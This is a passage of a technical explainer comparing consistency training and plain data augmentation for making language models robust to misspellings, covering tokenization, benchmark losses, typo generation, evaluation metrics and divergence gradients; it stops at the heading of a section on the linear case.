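# Consistency training between clean and misspelled text

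## Why typos change a model's answer, and two ways to train against it

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. For spelling, it starts from a clean–noisy pair, which is an original text and a copy with a few letters inserted, deleted, substituted or swapped. These edits, called character perturbations, leave the text readable, so a person still reads "develoment" as "development". The model processes both texts, and the training loss (the number that training minimizes) includes a penalty that grows with the difference between the two outputs. A simpler alternative, plain augmentation, skips the comparison and adds the misspelled copy to the training data with the same correct answer as the original.

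Models often manage this too, but not reliably, and the reason has to do with how text gets into them.

### From a misspelled word to a different answer

A language model does not receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token of their own, while unusual strings of letters break into several. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, published the actual splits for one word and three misspellings of it (another tokenizer might cut them differently):

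| Spelling | Edit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| development | none | development |
| develoment | one letter deleted | de / vel / oment |
| develpoment | two letters swapped | de / vel / p / oment |
| develfopment | one letter inserted | dev / elf / op / ment |

Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and the model's first layer takes these vectors as input. Dropping the "p" from "development" replaces its vector with the vectors for "de", "vel" and "oment", none of which has much to do with development. This changes the first layer's output. If the difference persists to the last layer, it shifts the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, sometimes enough to make a different answer the most likely.

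The model's layers repair much of the damage from a typo. Kaplan and colleagues misspelled single-token words and checked, at each layer of Llama2-7B, whether the vector at the word's last fragment was closest to the vector of the correctly spelled word. It was for about 40% of the misspelled words at the best layer, and for 66% in at least one layer. When they instead split correctly spelled words into arbitrary fragments, the figures were over 80% and 93.2%. This suggests that the model handles unusual splits fairly well but has more trouble with wrong letters.

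Larger models do better at this repair. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, using only items that each model got right when the text was clean. One stray character in the most important token cut accuracy to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version. They also switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. In the smallest model, this lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Some of the neurons that handle typos therefore seem to help in reading clean text too, which is a reason to check accuracy on clean text when training against typos.

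Typos lengthen a prompt by adding tokens. To test whether the extra length affects accuracy, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added fillers such as "um" instead of typos. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text and 84.0% with fillers. Typos from neighbouring keys in 10% of the words lowered the score to 70.6%, and swapped letters lowered it to 56.9%. Across 4,160 cases, the degree to which words were fragmented into tokens was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

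Fragmentation is only part of the explanation. Character errors like those made by scanning software broke words into even more pieces than swaps did, but they lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on GSM8K by only 4 points (95% to 91%), compared with 16 points for swaps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to scanning errors producing familiar fragments, while swaps produce strange ones. If they are right, both kinds of training have a better chance of working, because training can make strange fragments familiar.

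Training cannot recover all of the accuracy lost to typos. When a swap changed a numeral in a mathematics problem, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it changed only other words. A swap that turns 48 into 84 leaves a valid number, so a human reader would get the problem wrong too. Such an edit changes the meaning and so is not a character perturbation in the sense above, but benchmarks that insert typos at random still count the resulting errors.

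### How much typos still cost

Five years ago, typos lowered models' scores substantially even on easy tasks. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, found that edits like "firsdt" for "first" lowered the score of BERT, then a leading language model, from 90.4 to about 77 on sorting questions by type.

Typos lower the scores of newer models less, but still lower them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of typos on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column below is the robustness drop, the score on clean text minus the score on noisy text.

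| Model | Clean (%) | With typos (%) | Robustness drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 74.36 | 4.28 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 64.65 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 73.99 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 58.92 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 34.16 | 9.32 |

By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. Few people type that badly, so the results are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of what users experience.

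There is little evidence that reasoning before answering helps a model notice typos and work around them. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning shrank Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three kinds of word-level noise from 2.79 points to 2.38. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning made the drop larger for GPT-5.4. With neighbouring-key typos in 10% of the words, its score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. They used only 100 examples per benchmark for this comparison, so the gap between the two modes is a rough estimate.

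Large models also handle typos well in some cases. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. It scored 85.7% on clean questions, and 84.9%, 83.9% and 80.8% at noise rates (the share of the text that gets a typo) of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. But on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the same model's score fell from 0.784 to 0.529 at the highest rate. Typos may do less harm on multiple-choice questions because these offer a lot of redundant context and a short list of answers to pick from.

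In one of these studies, a noise rate of 0.1 lowered GPT-5.2's score by less than a point, while in another, misspelling 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's score by nine points. The studies used different tasks and typo generators, so their noise rates are not comparable.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the most extreme test in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted invisible characters after every visible one, which breaks up all the ordinary tokens. With one invisible character after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of the GSM8K problems, down from 94.4%, while Qwen3-30B dropped from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three, Qwen3-30B solved 2.2%. Nobody makes typos like this, so a milder variant is more informative. When the researchers fed in the problems as single-character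 tokens with no noise, Qwen3-32B scored 93.0% instead of 95.6%, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Strong models can evidently read text letter by letter, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the letters matter more than how they are split into tokens.

The problem is not limited to English. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports losses of up to 10.0 points for EXAONE-7.8B and 7.0 for Qwen3-4B when typos affect the letters inside Korean syllables. When the typos transposed those letters, EXAONE-7.8B lost more than the 2.4-billion-parameter EXAONE model, so larger models are not always more robust. Other kinds of careless typing do far less harm. Deleting spaces barely affected the Korean scores, and in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*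 (2026), typing everything in lower case caused no loss for 28 models.

### Three training objectives

Training a model against typos requires a way to score its outputs. For each input, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer or, when it generates text, to every possible next token. These probabilities are its output distribution. Cross-entropy measures how badly this distribution fits the correct answer. When there is one correct answer, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy of 0.105, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.511.

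KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) needs no correct answer. It measures how far one distribution, p, is from another, q, over the same options k:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) · log [ p(k) / q(k) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean text but 0.6 and 0.4 on the misspelled copy. The divergence is then 0.226 from clean to misspelled and 0.311 from misspelled to clean.

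Now write x for the clean text, x′ for its noisy copy, y for the correct answer, CE for cross-entropy and D for a penalty on the difference between the model's responses to x and x′. Three losses cover most of what researchers have tried:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | CE(x, y) + α · CE(x′, y) |
| Stability training | CE(x, y) + λ · D(x, x′) |
| Combined training | CE(x, y) + α · CE(x′, y) + λ · D(x, x′) |

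α sets how much the noisy copies count. *NAT* (Namysl et al., 2020) used the augmentation loss in this form to train models to label words in noisy text. λ is the penalty weight. D is a consistency penalty if it compares the two output distributions, usually by KL divergence, and a representation penalty if it compares the model's internal vectors.

Augmentation trains the model towards the correct answer on each text, and the two outputs agree if both reach it. The penalty pulls the outputs towards each other, whether or not they are correct. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 on both the clean text and the noisy copy, and the rest of the distribution also matches, the KL divergence is zero, although the cross-entropy is 1.609 on each text. Agreement, the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer to both members, can therefore rise while accuracy stays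 the same.

However, the penalty uses more information than a label, which names only one answer. The clean output also includes the probabilities the model assigns to the other answers, so it shows which ones came close. The penalty trains the model to match these probabilities on the noisy text, and it can do so even with unlabelled text.

### Where stability training came from

The stability loss comes from image recognition. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that networks gave different outputs for images people could not tell apart. In one example, a classifier scored "fox" at 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next.

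To fix this, they added random noise to every pixel of a training image, ran both versions through the network and penalized the distance between the results. For ranking similar images, they used the straight-line distance between the two output vectors. For classification, they named KL divergence, but the formula they printed is the cross-entropy of the noisy output against the clean one, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (the spread) of the clean output. Both formulas have the same effect on the noisy output, but cross-entropy also favours a more confident clean output, unless training holds that output fixed.

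Stability training leaves out the term CE(x′, y) because training on noisy images with labels led to underfitting, meaning the network no longer learned the original task properly. Its score on a ranking test fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with strong noise. Stability training scored 7,368 on the original images, slightly better than the ordinary network, and 7,360 on compressed copies, compared with the ordinary network's 7,286. On ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, it raised accuracy on heavily compressed images from 61.1% to 67.9% and barely changed accuracy on the originals.

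That result supports the penalty but is only limited evidence against augmentation. The ranking scores are the only direct evidence of underfitting. The ImageNet comparison is between stability training and a network trained without noise, and Zheng and colleagues did not report a run with both the noisy labels and the penalty. Strong noise on every pixel also degrades the whole image, whereas a typo in one word out of ten leaves the other nine intact, so there is no particular reason to expect the same underfitting with text. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence that plain augmentation with random typos works for translation. On German text with as many real misspellings as the researchers could insert, it raised the BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) from 12.49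 to 23.34, while lowering the score on clean text by 0.67.

Later comparisons of the two methods had mixed results. For images, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) found in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* that stability training matched or beat augmentation on specific distortions and was more robust to distortions absent from training. For labelling words in noisy text, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021) reports that augmentation generally performed better.

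Both of these comparisons test the penalty as an alternative to training on labelled misspelled text. Someone who has labelled data can do both, since making a misspelled copy takes almost no effort and the copy keeps the original's label. The more useful comparison for them is between plain augmentation and combined training, which tests whether comparing the two outputs helps once the model already sees misspelled text with labels.

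## Preparing clean–noisy pairs and a fair comparison

Plain augmentation and combined training both need misspelled text with correct labels. Few such datasets exist, so researchers take an ordinary labelled dataset and add the typos themselves. They have to decide how many errors to add, what kind, and to which texts, and each choice can bias a comparison between the two methods.

### Misspelling a word one character at a time

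The procedure in *NAT* is simple enough to run by hand. Its trick is to put an empty symbol, written ε, in every gap where a letter could go, so that an insertion becomes just another replacement. Take the word "train":

1. Put ε before the first letter and after every letter. This gives ε t ε r ε a ε i ε n ε.
2. For each of these eleven symbols, draw a replacement at random. The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, a table whose rows give the chance that each symbol turns into each other symbol or stays as it is. Most draws return the same symbol.
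3. Delete every ε and join up the remaining letters.

The draw in step 2 determines the type of edit:

| Edit | Draw | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | the ε after "a" becomes "k" | ε t ε r ε a k i ε n ε | trakin |
| Deletion | "i" becomes ε | ε t ε r ε a ε ε ε n ε | tran |
| Substitution | "a" becomes "o" | ε t ε r ε o ε i ε n ε | troin |

For training, NAT uses the simplest matrix, which splits the noise rate equally between the three edits. At a noise rate of 10%, each gap has a 3.3% chance of gaining a letter. Each letter has a 3.3% chance of being deleted and a 3.3% chance of being replaced by another letter, chosen uniformly at random.

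These small chances add up over a word. "Train" has six gaps and five letters, so the probability that it stays unchanged is 0.967⁶ × 0.933⁵, or about 58%. Adding noise to 10% of characters therefore misspells about 42% of five-letter words and 62% of nine-letter words. Similarly, in NAT's English test data, real scanning errors in 8.9% of the characters damaged 35.6% of the words. A 10% noise rate is thus much noisier when it refers to characters than when it refers to words, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

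The procedure almost never swaps two neighbouring letters, because it draws each replacement independently. Swaps did more damage than neighbouring-key typos in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so they seem worth adding as a separate operation. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), a comparison of two training algorithms, includes swaps as a separate operation in its typo test set.

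### How much noise a label can survive

The noisy copy keeps the original's label, so that label has to remain correct. *NAT* requires that a human reader could still infer the label from the misspelled word and its context, and assumes this is possible up to a character error rate of about 20%. Its models did best on scanned text after training at noise rates of 10% to 30%. This fits the assumption but doesn't really test it, because a model can benefit from noisy training text even if some of the labels are wrong.

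The safe rate also depends on the task. If a deleted letter turns "train" into "rain", a program that sorts whole news articles by topic will probably cope, because the rest of the article still mentions stations and tickets. But changing a digit in a maths problem changes the answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore leave digits and number words unchanged when they add typos to test questions. They concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, but the same exception makes sense for training pairs.

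Misspelled copies that change the meaning of the original harm both methods. Augmentation trains the model to give the original answer to a text that now means something else. The consistency penalty has a similar effect because it pulls the output on the altered text towards the output on the original. Using unlabelled text does not avoid this problem, because the penalty still assumes that both texts should have the same answer.

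### Random or realistic errors

Uniformly random edits imitate real errors crudely, but they are surprisingly hard to beat. The NAT researchers also trained on a confusion matrix estimated from real scanning errors, and it helped slightly at best. Their 2021 follow-up, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, suggests that this is because real errors cluster. Scanning leaves some passages free of errors and makes others almost illegible, whereas both the uniform and the estimated confusion matrices give most sentences a similar, moderate number of errors.

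To get closer to real errors, they trained a small translation model to turn clean text into erroneous text. They produced the training pairs automatically by rendering 10 million clean sentences as images in 90 fonts, distorting the images and running a text-recognition program, Tesseract 4, on the results. The trained generator picks each character at random according to its learned probabilities, so it can produce different errors for the same word.

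The table shows how well models found names in noisy English text. The models in the first row trained on clean text only, and all the others used plain augmentation. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct.

| Training noise | Tesseract 4 errors | Tesseract 3 errors | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.71 | 80.48 | 88.79 |
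| Uniform random edits | 88.01 | 85.59 | 90.77 |
| Matrix estimated from real errors | 88.62 | 85.29 | 90.82 |
| Learned generator, word by word | 89.39 | 85.38 | 90.92 |

On errors from the program it had learned to imitate, the generator gained 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for uniform random edits. On errors from an older version of the program and on human misspellings, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. Realistic noise is therefore worth using mainly when the source of the errors is known in advance. Training the generator need not take much data, since 1,000 sentence pairs were enough to beat random edits on Tesseract 4 errors.

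I̶t is less clear that clustering explains the gain.

The word-by-word generator mostly did better than a version that handled whole sentences, even though it can make one sentence noisier than another only through the words each contains.

Testing with random typos can greatly overstate the harm that users' typos would cause, at least on maths problems. Zhao and colleagues built a more realistic generator based on the keyboard. It substitutes neighbouring keys, swaps only letters typed by different hands, and picks long words more often than short ones. English-speaking raters judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 for random edits. Zhao and colleagues then tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on text with typos in 40% of words. On school maths problems, it scored 42.7 with keyboard typos and 26.0 with random ones. When it had to decide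 whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were almost equal (49.3 and 48.8).

### Searching for the pairs on which the model fails

Random misspelling wastes effort on copies that the model already handles, because when the two outputs match, the penalty is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. In *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, Park, Kim and Kang (2021) instead search for a copy on which the outputs differ as much as possible. Their method replaces whole tokens, so the copies contain different words rather than typos, but the same kind of search could also be used to choose misspellings.

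For each text, the method picks some token positions at random, up to a quarter of the text. A masked language model, which predicts words from their context, proposes ten candidates for each position. The method then estimates how much each candidate would increase the divergence between the two outputs and chooses the highest:

score = (e(new) − e(old)) · g

Here e is a token's vector, and g is the gradient, the direction in which changing the old token's vector increases the divergence fastest. Using the gradient to score every candidate avoids running the model on each one.

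The search starts from two identical texts, where the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction. Park and colleagues avoid this by sharpening the clean output, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012. The sharpened output differs from the ordinary one even when the texts are identical, so the gradient is no longer zero.

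The search helped most when labels were scarce. With ten labelled news articles per topic and a penalty on unlabelled ones, it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for choosing at random from the same ten candidates. With 2,500 labelled articles per topic, the difference was smaller, at 92.3% compared with 91.8%. Training with the search took about 2.5 times as long as standard training, while simpler ways of perturbing the text took about 1.7 times as long. Training for longer on random pairs might therefore achieve some of the same gain.

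My main worry about using this for typos would be a different one.

A search for the copy that changes the model's output most tends to pick copies whose meaning has changed, because their outputs should differ. One sample printed by Park and colleagues alters a musician's surname and moves the date of birth from 4 August to 8 August. They consider this harmless for sorting texts by topic but not for tasks that depend on facts. A search through the misspellings of "train" could easily pick "rain". A letter-level search would therefore need a filter, such as one that rejects any misspelling that is itself a dictionary word.

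### Comparing the penalty with augmentation fairly

Four training runs are enough to separate the effect of noisy labelled text from that of the penalty. A forward pass means passing a text through the model once.

| Run | Label on clean text | Label on noisy copy | Penalty | Forward passes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Plain augmentation | yes | yes | no | 2 |
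| Stability training | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Combined training | yes | yes | yes | 2 |

Plain augmentation and combined training differ only in the penalty if both use the same noisy copies. Making fresh copies in every epoch (one full pass through the training data) gives the model more variety, as the 2021 follow-up to NAT does. The two runs can still share copies if they generate them from the same random numbers. Hardest-pair selection makes this impossible because the choice depends on the model, but both runs can at least use the same selection method.

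The last three rows use the same number of forward passes only if each text has one noisy copy. If the penalty compares several copies or needs a search, augmentation should get the same amount of computation, through more labelled copies or more training steps. Otherwise a gain may come from the extra computation.

Tuning is easier to get wrong, because equal weights do not give two methods equal strength. *NAT* sets the weight of the noisy term to 1.0 for both augmentation and stability training, and calls its settings "rather arbitrary". In the earlier example, where the probability of one answer fell from 0.9 to 0.6, augmentation would add 0.511 to the loss if that answer was correct, more than twice the 0.226 that the KL divergence would add. Each method needs its own search over weights, with the same number of attempts and on data kept apart from the test set. In *NAT*'s search, weights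 from 0.5 to 2.0 worked best, and 5.0 lowered the score on clean text.

The augmentation also has to be good, because a weak baseline makes the penalty look more useful than it is. In image recognition, *TASER* (2026) adds a smoothness penalty to training against deliberately altered images. Without augmentation, the penalty raised accuracy on such images by 7.4 points. The gain fell to 1.3 points when training also used mirrored images, and with both mirroring and random cropping, the penalty lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Those augmentations are not misspellings, so the numbers don't carry over, but testing only without augmentation would have wrongly suggested that the penalty also helps when training uses mirroring and cropping.

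Text models show similar but smaller reversals. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a model that marks personal information in documents. Its developers ran each text through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and penalized the difference between the outputs. This raised F1 by 0.6 points with one training recipe and lowered it by 0.5 with a later one, although the two tests also covered different languages.

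Differences this small can come from chance. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, and changing it can reverse a result. In the same work on privacy tagging, a different modification changed the score by +0.37, +0.61 and −1.44 points with three seeds, so the first two alone would have suggested an improvement. The 2021 follow-up to NAT averages results over five seeds and applies a significance test, which seems a sensible minimum when the methods differ by a point or less. The test noise is also random, so it is best to generate the noisy test files once and test every model on them, as *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* does.

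Finally, the test should include kinds of noise that were absent from training. NAT trains its models on uniform random edits and tests them on scanning errors and real misspellings. The paper contrasts this with earlier translation work by Belinkov and Bisk, in which models became robust only to the noise they had trained on and got worse on other kinds. Testing on unseen noise is especially important for the penalty because, in image experiments by Laermann and colleagues, stability training had its clearest advantage on distortions absent from training.

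### Four scores and how they mislead

A comparison should report at least the clean score, the noisy score, the robustness drop and the agreement. The last two are tempting as summaries because they seem to measure robustness directly, but either can improve while the model gets worse. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 multiple-choice questions, once clean and once with typos:

| | Model A | Model B |
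|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 82 | 77 |
| Right on the clean version only | 8 | 3 |
| Right on the noisy version only | 2 | 1 |
| Same wrong answer on both | 4 | 17 |
| Two different wrong answers | 4 | 2 |
| Clean score | 90 | 80 |
| Noisy score | 84 | 78 |
| Robustness drop | 6 | 2 |
| Agreement | 86 | 94 |

Model B has the smaller drop and the higher agreement, but Model A is better on both clean and noisy text. B's drop is small partly because its score on clean text is already lower, and in 17 of its 94 agreements it gives the same wrong answer to both versions. If B were the result of adding a penalty to A, the penalty would have increased agreement as designed but made the model less useful.

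Dividing the noisy score by the clean score doesn't solve this, because the ratio also favours B (0.975 against 0.933). Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) propose this ratio as a measure of robustness in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, but they acknowledge that in their own example, the translation system that is more sensitive to noise is still the better choice for noisy text. The drop and the ratio are useful for the narrower purpose of separating typo tolerance from general improvement. If a method raises the clean and noisy scores by three points each, the unchanged drop suggests that it produced a better model in general rather than one that tolerates typos better.

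Real models can be consistently wrong too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on reworded multiple-choice questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that changed their answers less often tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%, which is what one would expect if they picked the same option number every time and so had perfect agreement.

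One remedy is to count a pair as a success only if both answers are right. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* to test language models that judge which of two answers is better. They argue that a consistently wrong judge is no more useful than an inconsistent one. By this measure, Model A scores 82 and Model B scores 77.

Agreement is still useful because it requires no labels and shows whether the penalty is working, which is not guaranteed. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a classifier of user requests was right only about 21.6% of the time but gave the same answer to the original and edited versions of 66.5% of requests. Adding a consistency loss left accuracy unchanged and lowered agreement to 58.8%. The edits changed whole words rather than individual letters.

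For translation, Niu and colleagues found that agreement correlated with their robustness ratio at 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair, and they suggest using agreement when no reference translations are available. But they didn't train any of their systems with a consistency penalty, which rewards agreement directly, so the correlation may well be weaker for models trained with one. Agreement is therefore a poor way to choose between combined training and plain augmentation, which has no such term in its loss. The noisy score is a better basis for that choice, along with a check that the clean score has not fallen.

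## Penalizing differences between outputs

A consistency penalty measures how far apart the model's output distributions are on the clean and misspelled text. The usual measure is the KL divergence from the clean output to the misspelled one, with the clean output held fixed. When the model already answers the clean text confidently and correctly, this penalty has almost the same effect as training on the misspelled copy with the correct label. The two methods differ when the clean answer is wrong or the penalty weight is large, and only the penalty works on unlabeled text.

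### How the label and the penalty change the noisy output

In a task with three classes, where the first is correct, a model might output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) on the clean text and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) on the noisy copy. The KL divergence from clean to noisy is about 0.227, and the cross-entropy of the noisy output is about 0.511.

These values matter less than their gradients, which determine how training changes the model. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per class, and raising a logit raises that class's probability. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the noisy logits is the noisy output minus the label, (1, 0, 0). The KL gradient with respect to the same logits is the noisy output minus the clean output.

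| Gradient on the noisy logits | Correct class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (noisy output − label) | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Penalty (noisy output − clean output) | −0.30 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so both the penalty and augmentation raise the correct class and lower the others. Their gradients point in directions about one degree apart, and the penalty's gradient is about three quarters as long as augmentation's. Here, a penalty with λ = 1 acts on the noisy output like augmentation with α = 0.75. The difference shrinks as the clean output approaches the label. If a model has nearly memorized the answers to its training texts, a penalty on those texts can add little beyond what augmentation provides.

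Suppose the model gets the clean text wrong, with an output of (0.20, 0.75, 0.05), while the noisy output stays the same. The augmentation gradient doesn't change, because the label doesn't. The penalty gradient becomes (0.40, −0.45, 0.05), so the penalty lowers the correct class and raises the wrong one, even though the model classified the noisy copy correctly. In combined training with both weights at 1, the gradients add up to (0.00, −0.15, 0.15), so the two gradients cancel on the correct class.

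On labelled text, this problem is usually temporary. The label on the clean text gives a gradient of (−0.80, 0.75, 0.05), which corrects the clean output, and the penalty then moves the noisy output in the right direction. An easy precaution is to add the penalty only once the model does well on clean text. Zheng et al. and Laermann et al. both found that adding it late worked about as well as using it from the start.

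### What each divergence punishes

One alternative to the KL divergence from the clean output to the noisy output is the KL divergence in the other direction. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each output to the midpoint of the two. The squared difference sums the squared differences between the outputs' probabilities, and the cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two output vectors.

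The table compares them on the mild typo above and on a severe one that changes the noisy output to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The clean output is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) in both cases. "Push" is how strongly the loss raises the noisy logit of the correct class.

| Loss | Value, mild | Push, mild | Value, severe | Push, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the label | 0.511 | 0.40 | 4.605 | 0.99 |
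| KL, clean to noisy | 0.227 | 0.30 | 3.898 | 0.89 |
| KL, noisy to clean | 0.314 | 0.43 | 2.530 | 0.07 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.064 | 0.08 | 0.526 | 0.02 |
| Squared difference | 0.148 | 0.24 | 1.621 | 0.04 |
| Cosine distance | 0.079 | 0.16 | 0.912 | 0.01 |

KL from clean to noisy is the only penalty here that still pushes hard on the correct class after a severe typo. The others multiply their push by the class's noisy probability, which is only 0.01, so their push is weakest when the typo has nearly eliminated the correct answer. *STEPS* (2026), which studies how a model learns to reason from a teacher, derives this difference between the two directions of KL. As the learner's probability for an answer approaches zero, KL from teacher to learner still pushes it up with a strength close to the teacher's probability, while the push from the reverse KL vanishes.

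KL from noisy to clean mainly penalizes the noisy output for giving probability to answers that have almost none in the clean output. Its gradient can also become very large. If the clean output is (0.9999, 0.0001) and the noisy one is (0.5, 0.5), the gradient on each noisy logit has a magnitude of about 2.30, compared with 0.50 for KL from clean to noisy.

Averaging the two directions can therefore give one more influence than the other. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) compared their gradients on a toy problem in which one distribution learns to imitate another. Early in training, the gradient from imitator to target was often more than three times as large as the other, and up to eight times as large. *SoftCLIP* (2023), which trains a model to match images with captions, still used the average successfully after the Jensen–Shannon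 divergence made training unstable.

A weak push has one advantage, which is that it limits the damage from misspellings that change the meaning, such as "rain" for "train".

Experiments on images give a different ranking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, compared several penalties on classifiers trained with altered images. They describe their baseline as augmentation without the penalty, so they appear to be testing combined training. The scores below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies every altered version correctly.

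| Alteration | Augmentation only | KL | Cosine | Squared difference of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 76.5 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| Rotation | 49.0 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Contrast | 77.7 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 |

The squared difference did best each time, but on the texture task it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.3% to 82.0%. It compared logits rather than probabilities, so its gradient grows as the logits move further apart instead of fading. Wang and colleagues found that penalties on probabilities did substantially worse.

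KL was also unreliable in a test on handwritten digits, where it averaged 68.7% with a spread of 41 points over three seeds. Two good runs and one at chance level would produce these numbers. However, Wang and colleagues say their KL penalty compares batches of paired vectors, so its poor results may not apply to the usual version, which compares the probabilities for each pair.

For typos, KL from clean to noisy is a sensible default, and the squared difference of logits is the main alternative to try. Laermann and colleagues recommend one-way KL whenever one copy is clearly the undistorted one, as correctly spelled text is. They found that averaging the KL in both directions worked better for rotated images, where neither copy is the reference.

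### Holding the clean output fixed

Without a stop-gradient, training can reduce the penalty either by improving the noisy output or by making the clean output more like the noisy one. In the mild example, the KL gradient on the clean logits is (0.16, −0.12, −0.04), so gradient descent lowers the correct class's logit. The label loss on the clean text has a gradient of only (−0.10, 0.07, 0.03), because the model is already confident. With λ = 1, the gradients sum to (0.06, −0.05, −0.01), so training makes the clean output worse as it moves toward the noisy one.

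A stop-gradient removes this effect by treating the clean output as a constant. It changes only the direction of the update, not the value of the penalty (*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, 2026). *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) implements it by computing the clean output with a fixed copy of the model's current parameters.

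The separation is incomplete because the same parameters produce both outputs, so an update for the noisy text also somewhat changes the output for the clean text. *AlphaMatch* (2020), a paper on learning from few labels, notes that researchers chose the stop-gradient because it worked better. It suggests that one-way learning interferes less with the labelled task, but leaves a full theoretical explanation as an open question.

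For typos, there is little reason to leave out the stop-gradient unless the penalty compares two misspelled copies of the same text, since neither copy is a better target than the other.

### Outputs longer than one label

For tasks that label every word, *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) computes the KL divergence for each word and takes the average. This requires the words in the two copies to line up. Misspelling a word doesn't change its position in the sentence, but deleting a space merges two words and shifts all the later ones.

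When a model generates text, its output distribution covers too many possible sequences to compare them all. The usual substitute is to give the model the same partial answer after the clean and the noisy input and compare the next-token probabilities. If the model generates the partial answers itself from the clean input, the KL divergences from clean to noisy at each position add up, on average, to the KL divergence between whole answers. Taking the partial answers from a reference answer is simpler, but the equality no longer holds. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* treats the token-level penalty as a practical stand-in and leaves open whether reducing it also brings the final answers closer together.

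### The linear case

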